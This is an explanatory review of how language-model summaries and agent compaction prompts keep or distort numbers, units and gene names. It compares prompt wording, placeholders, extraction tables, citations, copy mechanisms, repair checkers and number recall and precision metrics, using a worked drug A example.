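Compaction prompts are the easiest to compare because several developers publish theirs. *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reprints the prompt from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *Compaction*, a documentation page from Amazon's cloud service AWS, quotes part of Claude's default prompt and gives a sample replacement. Two stricter wordings come from OpenClaw's *Compaction*, a code change to an open-source AI agent, and from Coder, which makes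 the coding agent Mux.

| Prompt | What the model should keep | How exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Codex | "Any critical data, examples, or references needed to continue" | Left to the model |
| Claude, default | "anything that would be helpful" | Left to the model |
| Claude, sample replacement | "code snippets, variable names, and technical decisions" | Left to the model |
| Mux, sample addition | File paths and command output | "exact" |
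| OpenClaw, default | "all opaque identifiers" | "exactly as written" |

Under the Codex prompt, the model has to decide which data are critical, and it could round a critical number without breaking the instructions. The prompt also includes "Be concise", which is a reason to round.

OpenClaw's instruction has the strictest wording, but it covers only opaque identifiers, which are codes whose characters have no meaning of their own, such as the long random strings that label database records. An accession number would probably qualify, but the instruction doesn't cover an IC50 of 2.3 nM, because that isn't an identifier. OpenClaw's code includes an automatic test that checks only whether the instruction is in the prompt. The test uses a stand-in for the model, so it can't show whether real models follow the instruction.

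Custom instructions can also remove useful default ones. In Claude's compaction service, they replace the built-in prompt, so a developer who used AWS's sample would gain a line about variable names but lose the default request to record the next steps. Mux adds custom instructions to its built-in prompt by default.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, partly avoids the problem by leaving recent messages out of the summary. A program carries these messages over, so the model has no chance to miscopy them. Woolford and Suzuki (2026), in *Wait...what was I doing?*, report that after compaction, when earlier messages have been replaced by a summary, Claude Code tells the model that the latest messages are "kept verbatim", that the summary may be out of date, and where to find the full transcript. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes a similar option for developers.

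After Claude Code compacts a session into a summary, it re-reads up to five of the most recently modified files, according to Anthropic's documentation. For a file longer than 5,000 tokens, it restores only the file path, and a scientific paper is often about three times that long. A value the agent read in a paper early in the session therefore remains available only if the summary includes it or the agent opens the paper again. Users can tell Claude Code what the summary should focus on, which seems well worth doing before a long analysis of someone else's data.

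In tests on trials and company reports, researchers have mostly told the model to include numbers, avoid mistakes or add nothing. None of these instructions specifically requires the model to copy values exactly.

### Writing a better instruction

An instruction to copy values exactly is better if it names the kinds of value the reader needs, such as the sample size, the dose and the main effect. "Preserve all numbers" is too broad for a whole paper, and "preserve important numbers" leaves the choice to the model. The instruction also has to cover the unit, the comparator and the thing measured as well as the digits, because a model can copy "2.3" perfectly and still attach it to the wrong mutation.

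The instruction should also cover what to do when the results don't all fit. Without guidance, a model may shorten every result, for example by dropping the confidence intervals. Leaving out whole results is usually safer, because the remaining ones are complete.

Finally, the summary can list what it leaves out. Yang and colleagues describe an agent whose shortened history omitted code it had written. The agent concluded that the problem was already solved and kept repeating this conclusion until the session ended. The missing information was still in its files, but nothing prompted it to look there.

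Woolford and Suzuki tested such a notice in their compaction tool, which tells the agent what kinds of content it has removed and how to recover them. With the notice, 8 of the agents' 37 queries to the recovery tool were about earlier design decisions. Without it, none were. Agents with the notice also stuck to their original plan somewhat more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. The experiment used a single coding session and concerned plans rather than numbers, so it only modestly supports listing omissions in a summary of a paper.

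Here is an instruction for the passage about drug A, with a very tight word limit so that something has to go:

> Summarise the passage in at most 20 words, not counting the last line. Copy each number exactly, with its unit, its comparator (=, less than, about) and its confidence interval. Do not round, convert or recalculate. Copy drug, gene and mutation names exactly, including capitals, digits and hyphens. Use your own words for everything else. Keep each value in the same sentence as the thing it measures. Give the dose and the comparison group with the trial result. Put the effect on the marker first, then the IC50s. Give both IC50s or neither. If space runs out, leave out whole results rather than shortening a value. In the last line, list what you left out.

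A summary that follows it would be:

Drug A (2.5 mg a day) reduced the marker by 0.37 mmol/L compared with placebo (95% CI 0.02 to 0.72). This summary leaves out the number of adults, the p-value and the IC50s for two EGFR mutations.

The first line has 19 words, and even stating the two IC50s tersely would add about nine more. The rule to give both or neither matters because a reader who saw only 45.1 nM would think the drug much less potent than it is against T790M. The wording is untested, and a prompt for a full paper would need its own list of results.

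### Asking for more numbers

Experiments that compare summaries of the same text with and without an instruction to copy values exactly are hard to find. The closest ones tested looser instructions. One of the most detailed, a study of company reports by Cao and colleagues, is now two years old. They tried to make GPT-4 use more numbers, particularly from tables. One prompt added "Please include specific numeric values and key statistics", another asked for the values in the tables, and a third combined the two. In a fourth, they gave the model steps to follow and told it not to fabricate numbers, to verify its calculations, to round correctly and to give each number its original context.

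| Prompt for GPT-4 | Numbers per summary | Found only in the report's tables | Not found in the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 5.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 (8%) |
| Include key numbers | 14.3 | 0.7 | 2.0 (14%) |
| Include numbers from tables | 9.4 | 0.2 | 0.9 (10%) |
| Both requests | 18.9 | 1.3 | 3.2 (17%) |
| Step by step | 11.3 | 2.2 | 1.0 (9%) |

Adding a single sentence to the prompt more than doubled how many numbers a summary contained, so the model was able to include more than it did under the plain request. But the share of numbers that appeared nowhere in the report also rose, from 8% to 14%, and to 17% with both requests. Many of these were probably legitimate, since Cao and colleagues found that about 86% of such numbers in Claude 2.0's summaries came from simple operations such as rounding or subtraction. None of the prompts told the model to copy values unchanged, and one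 that did might have kept this share down.

Asking for numbers from tables had little effect on how much the summaries used numbers that appeared only in tables. The step-by-step prompt worked much better, perhaps because it named the kinds of table to look for, such as income statements and balance sheets.

Cao and colleagues also checked ten summaries by each of two models for wrong numbers. The step-by-step prompt reduced errors a lot for GPT-4 but not for Claude 2.1. This evidence is thin, because at GPT-4's usual error rate of 5.74%, ten plain summaries would contain only about three wrong numbers. The figures for the special prompts also seem to come from ten reports each, since 13.99%, for example, matches 20 of 143 numbers. Cao and colleagues describe their prompts' success as limited, and even the best prompt produced a lower density of numbers than Claude 2.1 did with a plain request.

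*When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) found a similar trade-off with training instead of prompts. Training a model on numerical skills made it better at arithmetic but raised its rate of invented numbers, while extra ordinary training data did not have this effect. The study suggests that the model wrote numbers more fluently and more often without becoming more careful about where they came from. An instruction to include more numbers could have the same side effect, so there is good reason to pair it with one against rounding and recalculating.

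Step-by-step reasoning also helped in *EpiNarrate* (2026), a system that writes accounts of epidemic projections from numerical data. Without this reasoning, its factual fidelity score fell from 100% to 70%, mainly because the model made mistakes in figures it had to derive. Removing a different component, which set out how the scenarios relate to one another, left the numbers correct but cut coverage from 0.78 to 0.28. Accuracy and coverage therefore seem to need separate support.

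### Asking for accuracy

A general request for accuracy might seem a reasonable substitute for a detailed instruction. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, found that it can backfire. They collected 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles from ten models and checked whether the conclusions were broader than those in the source. A conclusion counted as broad if it did any of three things:

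- described a whole category without a quantity, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- used the present tense, where the past tense would limit the finding to the people studied
- recommended an action

Some models received three versions of the request. One simply asked for a summary, one told the model to take a deep breath and work step by step, and one included the words "do not introduce any inaccuracies". The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts had a broad conclusion, compared with only 20 of the original abstracts.

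| Model | Plain request | Step by step | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34 | 37 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50 | 50 | 56 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 75 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 76 | 93 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 68 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 39 | 24 |

Asking for accuracy made broad conclusions more common in five of the six models. Across the study, it raised the odds of a broad conclusion by a factor of 1.90 (95% CI 1.11 to 3.26; p = 0.020, just under the study's threshold of 0.025). DeepSeek accounts for more than half of the total rise in the table. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drew broad conclusions in seven fewer summaries, a difference that could easily be chance.

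Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that the accuracy prompt may have worked like telling people not to think of a pink elephant, but they had no way to test this. Another possible explanation is that the prompt led to longer summaries, which would have contained more sentences that could count as broad. The analysis did not adjust for length.

The result concerns the scope of claims, not the accuracy of numbers. A summary can copy every value correctly and still count as too broad because it uses the present tense. But the two problems overlap, because numbers often set the scope of a finding. One abstract reported that dulaglutide, given once a week at 0.75 or 1.5 mg, controlled blood sugar better than placebo through 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3's summary called it "an effective and safe treatment option" for them, leaving out the dose, duration and comparison group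 that limited the original claim.

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend avoiding accuracy prompts such as "Do not introduce any inaccuracies". That prompt gives the model nothing specific to do. They also propose that developers make models report findings in the past tense. Their study didn't test that instruction, but anyone can check whether a model has followed it.

They also found that the odds of a broad conclusion were 76% lower when they turned off the randomness in how models choose tokens. For exact copying, by contrast, turning it off made almost no difference with Qwen3-8B. A model probably has several acceptable ways to phrase a conclusion but only one correct next digit, so randomness can affect the phrasing more.

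### Forbidding additions

*Faithful by Design* used more specific prompts. They instructed GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to summarise a trial record in 150 to 200 words for healthcare providers, patients or insurers. The models had to use only information in the record and acknowledge missing data rather than fill it in.

The worst scores were nevertheless for unsupported claims. The 51 rated outputs averaged 1.55 on a scale where 3 means fully faithful and 1 means a clear violation. Since an output can lose at most two points, at least 37 of the 51 must have contained some unsupported material. Factual accuracy, which covers effect sizes, percentages and p-values, averaged 2.29, so at least 18 outputs fell short of full marks. The handling of statistical significance and confidence intervals averaged 2.73.

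These figures show that an instruction to add nothing often fails, though a single annotator gave all the ratings and even a small imprecision lowered the rating by a point. They can't show whether the instruction helped, because every prompt included it. The prompts also didn't tell the models to copy values exactly.

*Faithful by Design* tested one change to this set-up. For each trial, a search system added ten related abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, with an instruction to use them only as background. A separate program then estimated the probability that the trial record supported each sentence of the summary. The average estimate rose by 0.0125, and the share of sentences with an estimate above 0.5 rose by 1.3 percentage points.

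With 1,800 pairs of summaries, even a gain this small is statistically significant, but it seems unlikely to make a practical difference. The program's estimates also had essentially no correlation with the annotator's ratings for unsupported claims (−0.058), so we can't use them to judge whether this most common problem improved. Because the abstracts and the new instruction were introduced together, we can't separate their effects.

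### Naming the items

The best evidence that an instruction can help comes from the medical newsletter discussed earlier, where listing the items to include nearly doubled the share of summaries with the correct sample size.

A similar problem occurs when models write training text for other models. In *Accordion-Thinking* (2026), a model rewrote long chains of reasoning as short summaries of each step, and other models were trained on the result. A lax prompt often produced summaries such as "I calculated the result", without the result. This is the same kind of omission as mentioning a second IC50 without its value. A strict prompt, which required each summary to contain everything needed to continue, led to significantly more accurate models. However, the comparison measured the accuracy of the trained models, not the values in the summaries, and the two prompts differed in several ways.

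Even fairly specific instructions can fail. They failed when five recent models wrote an abstract of Liu and colleagues' paper, and when Claude Opus 4.8 compacted a long list of web addresses.

These results suggest that instructions prevent omissions better than wrong values. A model can easily include a sample size it would otherwise have skipped, but if it has matched a number to the wrong group, telling it to copy the number exactly won't correct the mistake.

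### Conflicts with other instructions

Prompts often ask for exact values but also set conflicting requirements, most obviously a word limit. The trial result in the summary of drug A takes 19 words with its dose, comparison group and interval. At that rate, a 200-word summary has room for about ten results and nothing else, so a model can't report all the outcomes of a large trial within the limit. If the prompt doesn't say which instruction takes priority, the model will break one of them. If it keeps to the word limit, a reader may not realise that it broke the instruction about values.

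In Mux's documentation, the built-in prompt asks for a concise summary, but Coder's sample addition asks for exact command output, which can run to thousands of lines. It would be more workable to name the parts of the output that matter, such as error messages and test results.

Asking for plain language conflicts mainly with keeping technical identifiers exact. A general reader gains little from "EGFR-T790M", and a model that replaces it with "a drug-resistant form of the tumour" is doing what the user asked. The exact name can follow the plain description in brackets, as with old and new gene symbols. If the summary has no room for both, the user should state in the prompt which readers come first.

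Telling a model to use its own words is a less obvious risk. People usually do this for a good reason, to avoid copying whole sentences from the source, but numbers can't be reworded the way ordinary text can. Rewording can also separate a value from its label, as in the flawed summary of drug A. The instruction above therefore applies "your own words" only to the text around the values and names.

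### Rounded figures and misprints

There is a serious case against giving lay readers exact values. Most have no use for the second decimal place of 0.37 mmol/L, and a sentence full of intervals and p-values may put them off the finding altogether. Risk communication specialists often recommend natural frequencies, which express a risk as a count of people instead of a percentage.

Suppose a disease affects 2% of people, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Of 1,000 people, 20 have the disease and 18 of them test positive. Of the 980 who don't have it, 49 also test positive. So only 18 of the 67 people who test positive, or about 27%, have the disease. Given only the percentages, many readers would conclude that someone who tests positive almost certainly has it. A summary that copied the three percentages exactly would be faithful, but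 most readers would probably learn more from the counts.

Plain-language summaries should still include quantities, though. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli et al., 2025) examined statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", which omit how many people benefit and by how much. Laypeople, scientists and language models interpreted such statements differently. A rounded number would leave less room for misunderstanding than no number.

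Converting a figure can also introduce errors, because the model may get the calculation wrong or need information that the source doesn't contain. A paper might report that a drug cuts the risk of a stroke by a quarter without giving the original risk. That could mean three strokes instead of four in every 1,000 patients, or 30 instead of 40 in every 100, and a model asked for a natural frequency might invent the original risk. The result for drug A can't be converted to a natural frequency, because it is an average change in a marker and not a count of people.

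It is usually best to give the plain figure with the exact one beside it, as in "about 0.4 mmol/L (0.37; 95% CI 0.02 to 0.72)" or "18 of the 20 people with the disease test positive (90%)". The plain figure is easy to read, and the exact one lets readers check the conversion. If the brackets would clutter a short lay summary, the exact values can go in a list underneath.

Another objection is that exact copying repeats the source's mistakes. Suppose the paper about drug A had misprinted the p-value as 0.38. The 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.72 excludes zero, which normally means a p-value below 0.05, so it contradicts the misprinted p-value. A model that copied both would pass on the error, and many readers wouldn't notice.

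Letting the model correct it silently would be worse. The summary would attribute to the paper a number it doesn't contain, and the correction might be wrong, since the misprint could equally be in the interval. It is safer to tell the model to copy the value and flag the conflict, for example "p = 0.38 as printed, which does not fit the confidence interval". The model can't be relied on to spot every conflict, since the AI reviewers described earlier barely marked papers down for contradictory numbers.

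## What can be done besides instructing the model?

A model instructed to copy values exactly still has to write every digit itself. Ordinary software can copy a string without error, so the alternatives use software for part of the job. Some change what the model reads, some insert values while it writes, and others check the finished summary.

### Placeholders

A program can replace each value in the source with a marker, called a placeholder, and store the value separately. The model summarises the marked text, and the program then puts the values back. For drug A, the model would read:

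> In {V1} adults, drug A ({V2}) lowered the marker by {V3} against placebo ({V4}; {V5}). It inhibited EGFR-T790M with an IC50 of {V6} and EGFR-L858R with an IC50 of {V7}.

Here {V6} stands for "2.3 nM" and {V7} for "45.1 nM". Because the program stores each number with its unit, "2.3 nM" can't become "2.5 nM" or "2.3 mM".

But the model still decides where each marker goes. It could write:

> Drug A lowered the marker by {V3} ({V5}) and was most potent against EGFR-L858R (IC50 {V6}).

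Once the program restores the values, this sentence gives the exact effect and p-value but makes the same false claim about potency as the flawed summary in the first section. Placeholders may encourage this mistake, because a model given only {V6} and {V7} can't determine which IC50 is lower.

The text given to the model can show each value inside its placeholder, as in "{V6: 2.3 nM}", as long as the model writes only the placeholder's name. Placeholders usually have to hide the values because they are used to keep personal data from an outside AI service, but summarising scientific text doesn't require this. A placeholder can also stand for a value together with its label, such as "EGFR-T790M (IC50 2.3 nM)", so that the model can't separate the two.

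Privacy research gives some idea of how well markers survive. In *Reversible Pseudonymisation of Documents Sent to External LLMs*, Beskorovainyi (2026) had two small models, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4, write a summary and a reply letter for each of 190 invented documents in UK English and 190 in Russian. The models altered 65 of the English markers, but the restoring program recognised them all. The scoring program reported one failure in 760 English answers, and that was a scoring error. In Russian, only 94.6% of name markers were restored correctly with the weaker model, mainly because Russian names change their endings and the restoring program often chose the wrong one, which isn't a problem for numbers in English.

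The test used names, addresses and account numbers instead of measurements. It didn't count omitted markers as failures or check whether each value returned to the right place. Qwen3.5 also invented 21 markers in its English answers, and no program can restore these because they have no original values. *PromptGraph* (2026) describes another privacy system, which leaves invented or rewritten markers as they are instead of guessing what they stand for. That seems right for summaries too, since a reader will notice a stray {V9} but probably not a wrong number.

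### Extracting the values first

A model or a program can first list the findings in a table that keeps each value with its context, and a model can then write the summary from the table instead of the paper. This should make misattribution less likely.

| Finding | Value | Uncertainty | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in the marker | 0.37 mmol/L | 95% CI 0.02 to 0.72; p = 0.038 | 2.5 mg a day, against placebo, 212 adults |
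| IC50 for EGFR-T790M | 2.3 nM | Not given | Not given |
| IC50 for EGFR-L858R | 45.1 nM | Not given | Not given |

The table resembles the fact store that Zahn and Chana built for AI agents, but it covers one paper and a person can check it in a minute. It is also a good place for calculations, such as the ratio of the two IC50s, which a program can do instead of the model.

*LOOMSUM* (2026) describes a system for long documents with tables that extracts claims, arranges them in a plan and has a model write from the plan. Extracting whole sentences may also help. In *GenerationPrograms* (2025), summaries made only of extracts scored highest on an automatic check of faithfulness, but summaries written from extracts scored nearly as high.

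The clearest measurement of the benefit comes from health data. Cheng, Han and Sun (2026), in *Think Fast, Talk Smart*, had six models write short sleep reports for 280 nights of recordings. When code did the comparisons and chose the facts, leaving the model only the wording, an average of 0.7% of the numbers were wrong or unsupported. When the model did everything in one step, 11% to 54% were, depending on the model, or 3% to 39% with a more detailed prompt that included examples. In one of these errors, the model wrote that a user had slept 1 hour 38 minutes less than average, when the difference was 1 hour 9 minutes.

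Code can read sleep recordings directly, but a model usually has to extract the findings from a paper. The error rate rose from 0.7% to 4.8% when a model prepared the list of facts for the writer, even though code had done all the calculations, and to 16.9% when a model made the comparisons. The two higher rates are probably a better guide to summaries of papers.

Extraction also introduces errors. In *From Papers to Property Tables* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro extracted data from 30 materials science papers and was more than 90% accurate on all but three. But it left out some values and recorded a speed of 594 m/s as 590 m/s. The study accepted 590 as a small rounding difference. If a summariser used the extracted table, however, it would repeat the wrong speed, and checking the summary against the table would not reveal the error. The table therefore needs checking against the paper.

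A correct table doesn't guarantee a correct summary. *Where to Decompose* (2026) tests systems that write reports on nerve and muscle examinations from a filled-in form. When the form was entirely correct, the findings extracted from the finished report scored 0.906 instead of 1, though the extraction may have caused some of the loss. Qwen3-8B followed the instruction to use the form in only 37% of cases.

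The most reliable method leaves the model very little to decide. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls its version claim-locked reporting. A program fixes each finding's source, numbers, direction (an increase or a decrease) and permitted strength of wording. The program then prints the findings, and the model writes only the text that connects them. The paper compares this with other methods on 30 clinical trial results, with four reports per result for each method. The table leaves out reports whose direction was unclear.

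| Method | Reports that reversed the direction |
|---|---|
| Model chooses values, program prints them | 17 of 119 (14.3%) |
| Model writes freely | 14 of 117 (12.0%) |
| Model writes, then a second step checks and rewrites | 11 of 109 (10.1%) |
| Model cites its evidence | 6 of 108 (5.6%) |
| Program fixes and prints the findings | 0 of 116 |

Having a program print the values did nothing to prevent reversals when the model still chose which values to print. Placeholders have the same weakness.

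The zero in the last row is less impressive than it looks, because the data already included the correct direction, as judged by human annotators. All the methods received it, but only the claim-locked system printed it directly. For a new paper, a person or a model would first have to identify the direction correctly.

### Quotation by reference

A model can write a pointer to a value and let software insert the value itself. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write basketball reports this way. Where a report needed the visiting team's city, for example, the model wrote the name of that field in the match data, and a program replaced it with "Portland".

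These pointers work better than anonymous placeholders because the model sees both the value and a descriptive name for it. Three of the researchers checked the pointers in reports on 20 games and judged more than 99.5% of them right in context. This is the best evidence that misplaced values can be rare, although the models worked from a clean table. Searching the finished reports for matching values identified the right field only 35% to 46% of the time, probably because many players have the same statistics. In up to 4% of the basketball reports, depending on the model and prompt, the model pointed to a field that the program couldn't find, and the report showed "undefined". The links made people about 20% faster at checking the text.

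Some current models offer a version of this for ordinary documents. Anthropic's *Citations* explains that the software divides a text into sentences, Claude indicates which of them support each claim, and the software fills in the quotation and its location instead of Claude retyping the passage. Anthropic guarantees that each citation points to a real place in the supplied documents.

The guarantee doesn't cover the sentence Claude writes. The passage about drug A gives both IC50s in one sentence, so a model could write "most potent against EGFR-L858R (IC50 2.3 nM)" and cite that sentence. The citation would be valid and the quotation exact, but the claim would be wrong. A reader who opened the citation could see the error, and developers can make such errors easier to spot by dividing the document into smaller blocks, with one finding in each.

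Citations are also useful in the extraction step, because they let a person check each row of the table against the paper. Anthropic advises asking the model for one line per value and having a program turn the lines into a table. The program must check that every line has a value and a citation, because either may be missing. Asking for structured data alone can produce few or no citations. Images and scanned pages without readable text can't be cited, so this method doesn't work for values that appear only in a figure.

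Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes checking each number just before the reader sees it. The model attaches the identifier of a stored record to each number it writes, and a program compares the number with that record. The rules can vary with the kind of value, so a dose might have to match exactly, while a growth rate could be rounded to one decimal place. Numbers that pass get a visible mark, and the rest appear without one.

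Solatorio proves that no number can get the mark unless it matches the record it cites, but doesn't measure how often models attach identifiers or how many errors the method prevents. The check also ignores the surrounding words, so 2.3 nM could match its record and get the mark in a sentence about the wrong mutation.

### Copy mechanisms inside the model

Researchers once built copying into the summariser. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) applied the best-known design, the pointer-generator network, to news articles. Without copying, summarisers of that period could write only whole words from a fixed vocabulary, 50,000 words in this paper, and replaced any other word with "UNK" (unknown). They would have lost most gene symbols and many exact values.

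A pointer-generator network can either choose a word from its vocabulary or copy one from the source. At each step it calculates the probability of every possible next word w:

P(w) = p_gen × P_vocab(w) + (1 − p_gen) × (sum of a_i over the places where w occurs in the source)

Here p_gen is the weight on choosing from the vocabulary, P_vocab(w) is the probability of w when the network chooses from the vocabulary, and a_i is the attention on position i in the source, or how strongly the network draws on the word there.

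Suppose the network has reached the first IC50 in a summary of the passage about drug A. Neither value is in its vocabulary, so P_vocab is 0 for both. If p_gen is 0.2, and the attention is 0.7 on "2.3" and 0.2 on "45.1", then

P(2.3) = 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56

P(45.1) = 0.2 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16

A pointer network copies "2.3" as a single unit, so it can't get one digit wrong, but it can still copy the wrong value if it attends to the wrong place. Chawla, Krishna and Srinivasan (2019), in *Improving generation quality of pointer networks via guided attention*, traced factual errors in these networks' summaries to attention moving wrongly between parts of an article. They also found that the networks learned to copy most of the time, which made the summaries less abstractive.

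The mechanism added only 1,153 parameters to a network of about 21.5 million. It raised the score on ROUGE-1, a measure of how many words a summary shares with a human-written one, from 31.3 to 36.4. ROUGE doesn't measure whether the numbers were right. Zhang and colleagues also point out that these older mechanisms did not aim at exact copying.

Copy mechanisms had become a standard part of abstractive summarisers and also improved early pre-trained models, according to *May the Force Be with Your Copy Mechanism* (2021). Despite this success, they largely fell out of favour with the arrival of self-attention, according to *Copy-Paste Language Models* (Godey and Artzi, 2026). Self-attention lets a model draw on all the earlier text, and the induction heads described above copy from it without a separate component. The move from whole words to tokens also removed the vocabulary problem, since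 a model can spell out any name in pieces.

Godey and Artzi argue for bringing back the separate component. They trained models of up to 1.7 billion parameters with and without one, and tested whether they could find a seven-digit number in a long text. In models that could otherwise look back only 256 tokens at a time, the component raised accuracy from 14.3% to 99.4%. In models that could already use the whole text, accuracy rose only from 49.7% to 54.8%, and scores on a set of summarising tasks fell slightly. The benefit for large models is therefore uncertain. CopyGen, the plug-in described earlier, controls copying without retraining the model.

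### Checking and repairing

Other systems let the model write freely and deal with errors afterwards. HERMAN, built by Zhao and colleagues in 2020, chose the best of several candidate summaries. To train it, they replaced a date, sum or other quantity in news summaries with another of the same type from the same article, so it learned specifically to recognise misattributed values. It could tell the original summaries from the altered ones about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

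Zhao and colleagues then used HERMAN to rank candidates from three summarisers. The chosen summaries contained slightly more quantities on average than the summarisers' first choices, so HERMAN wasn't simply favouring summaries with fewer numbers. For the strongest summariser, BART, the share of a summary's words that also appeared in the human-written one rose from 41.5% to 43.5%. But always choosing the shortest candidate raised it to 47.0%, which suggests that this measure is a poor guide to whether quantities are correct.

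In a small, more direct test, three volunteers compared pairs of summaries that differed in one quantity. All three agreed on which summary was more faithful in 19 pairs, choosing HERMAN's in 12 and the original in 7. If they had no real preference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 36% of the time. In 21 pairs, at least two volunteers considered both summaries equally unfaithful. Ranking can't help when every candidate is wrong, and it sometimes made the result worse. For an article about the death of a three-year-old girl, HERMAN chose a summary that gave her age as six.

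Newer systems can change the text. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an AI research agent that receives a list of permitted numbers before it drafts a results table. A program then compares every number in the table with the recorded measurements, allowing a 1% difference for rounding. This tolerance is too loose for exact counts because it would accept 47269 for 47279, the change to a galaxy count mentioned in the first section.

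*Symbolic Augmentation Closes a Canonical-Equivalence Blind Spot in Neural Fact-Checkers* (2026) describes a checker that sorts numerical errors in summaries by type, such as a wrong unit or scale, and can suggest the smallest edit to correct each one. If the source doesn't support a phrase, the checker suggests deleting it.

Small edits are safer than asking a model to rewrite the sentence. While building the test data for that checker, the researchers prompted a model to introduce specific numerical errors into summaries. In 116 of 1,500 items, it also added an unrequested superlative or claim about causes or significance. In Fan and colleagues' tests on brain-imaging reports, adding a step that checked and rewrote the draft increased the count of numbers with no match in the evidence (0.90, against 0.55 for free writing) and more than doubled the time taken. The tests covered only 20 reports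 per method, but the result is a good reason to check a summary again after any rewrite.

Correcting the number alone may not be enough. Suppose a checker detects the wrong IC50 for EGFR-L858R in the flawed summary of drug A, which is already hard to do. Replacing 2.3 with 45.1 would produce "most potent against EGFR-L858R (IC50 45.1 nM)", which has the right value but still the wrong conclusion. The repair has to correct every claim that depends on the number, or delete the whole clause.

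### Which errors each method stops

| Method | Alteration | Misattribution | Omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placeholders | Stops it for marked values | Doesn't stop it | Needs a required list |
| Model writes from a table | Makes it rarer | Makes it rarer | Needs a required list |
| Program prints fixed findings | Stops it if the table is right | Stops it if the table is right | Stops it for listed findings |
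| Pointers to named fields | Stops it for inserted values | Rare in one test | Needs a required list |
| Citations to passages | Stops it in the quotation only | Makes it easier to spot | Doesn't stop it |
| Copy mechanism in the model | Probably makes it rarer | Doesn't stop it | Doesn't stop it |
| Check and repair | Depends on the checker | Depends on the checker | Needs a required list |

Placeholders and pointers also make unsupported numbers easier to catch, because a program can flag any digits that the model typed itself.

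To prevent omissions, someone has to decide in advance which values the summary must contain. For drug A, the list might include the effect with its confidence interval and both IC50s. If the model writes markers, a program can check that each required marker appears, without needing a rule for whether "about 0.4" counts as 0.37. If a marker is missing, the program can prompt the model again.

Without such a list, the choice of numbers can depend heavily on chance. Fan and colleagues generated brain-imaging reports several times from the same results. When the model wrote freely, only 32% of the numbers that appeared in any of the compared reports appeared in all of them. The figure was 61% when the model chose values for a program to print, and 98.5% when the findings were fixed beforehand. A required list makes the choice consistent, but someone still has to guess what readers will need.

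These methods can also be combined. For an important paper, a model could extract the findings with a citation for each, and a person could check them and choose the essential ones. The model would then write the summary using markers that each stand for a value and its label, and a program would replace the markers with the text they stand for and check that none were missing. Nobody seems to have tested this whole sequence on summaries of papers, and for a single abstract it would probably take longer than reading the abstract.

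## How are the numbers in a summary matched with those in the source?

Every automatic check of a summary's numbers needs a rule for when two numbers count as the same. Software usually extracts the numbers from both texts, normalises them (puts them in a common form, so that 2,500 and 2500 become identical) and compares them. A poor choice at any of these steps can make the check flag correct numbers or miss errors.

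### Number recall and number precision

The comparison gives two scores:

number recall = numbers found in both texts / numbers in the source

number precision = numbers found in both texts / numbers in the summary

Omitting a number lowers recall, adding an unsupported one lowers precision, and altering one lowers both. *FinLFQA* (Long, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of answers to financial questions, uses the same formulas with an expert's answer in place of the source.

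Nakajima and Mizuno publish their matching rule in full, so anyone can try it on the passage about drug A. A numeral is a run of digits with any thousands separators, decimal part and percent sign. A run that starts right after a letter or another digit doesn't count. Their program then deletes the separators, keeps one copy of each numeral and accepts only exact matches. They calculated recall, but the same matches also give precision.

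| Text | Numerals extracted |
|---|---|
| Source passage | 212, 2.5, 0.37, 95%, 0.02, 0.72, 0.038, 2.3, 45.1 |
| Flawed summary | 0.4, 0.05, 2.3 |

Only 2.3 appears in both lists, so recall is 1/9 (11%) and precision is 1/3 (33%). The summary is bad and both scores are low, but they don't reflect its worst error, the misattributed IC50. That value, 2.3, counts as a match, while the two numerals that don't match are only rounded or vague. Changing "EGFR-L858R" to "EGFR-T790M" would correct the misattribution without changing either score.

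The summary that followed the detailed instruction earlier has five of the source's nine numerals and no others, so its precision is 100% and its recall is 56%. That recall is fine for a summary limited to 20 words. Recall is more informative if someone first lists the values the summary needs and the program counts only those.

Precision overstates accuracy when the source is long, because a wrong number may appear in the paper by chance. If a paper contains 40 of the 90 whole numbers from 10 to 99, a random number in that range has a 44% chance of matching. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of AI agents that extract values from datasheets, checked for chance matches by scoring each claim against the extraction for a different item. Of 600 mismatched pairs for each model, 13 passed for one model and 17 for another. Scoring each summary against the wrong paper would give a similar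 baseline for chance matches.

### What extraction misses

Nakajima and Mizuno's rule ignores minus signs, so it treats −0.37 and 0.37 as the same numeral, and a summary could turn a fall into a rise without lowering its score. Including the sign can cause ranges to be misread. Carstensen (2026), in *PlotPick*, tested how well models read values from charts, using a rule that treats a hyphen directly before a digit as a minus sign. This rule reads the range "0-10" as 0 and −10. A confidence interval printed as "0.02-0.72" would also get a negative upper limit.

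The rule also drops units, so 2.3 nM and 2.3 mM match. It skips digits inside most names, which is sensible because the 790 in T790M isn't a quantity, but it means that the error "EGFR-T970M" isn't penalised. A digit directly after a hyphen is still counted, so the protein name IL-6 adds a 6 to the list. Nakajima and Mizuno's separate count of capitalised terms would catch the misspelt mutation, since the flawed summary keeps only two of the source's three terms (EGFR-L858R and IC50). That count wouldn't catch a wrong drug name in the middle of a sentence, because generic names such as atorvastatin start with a lowercase letter.

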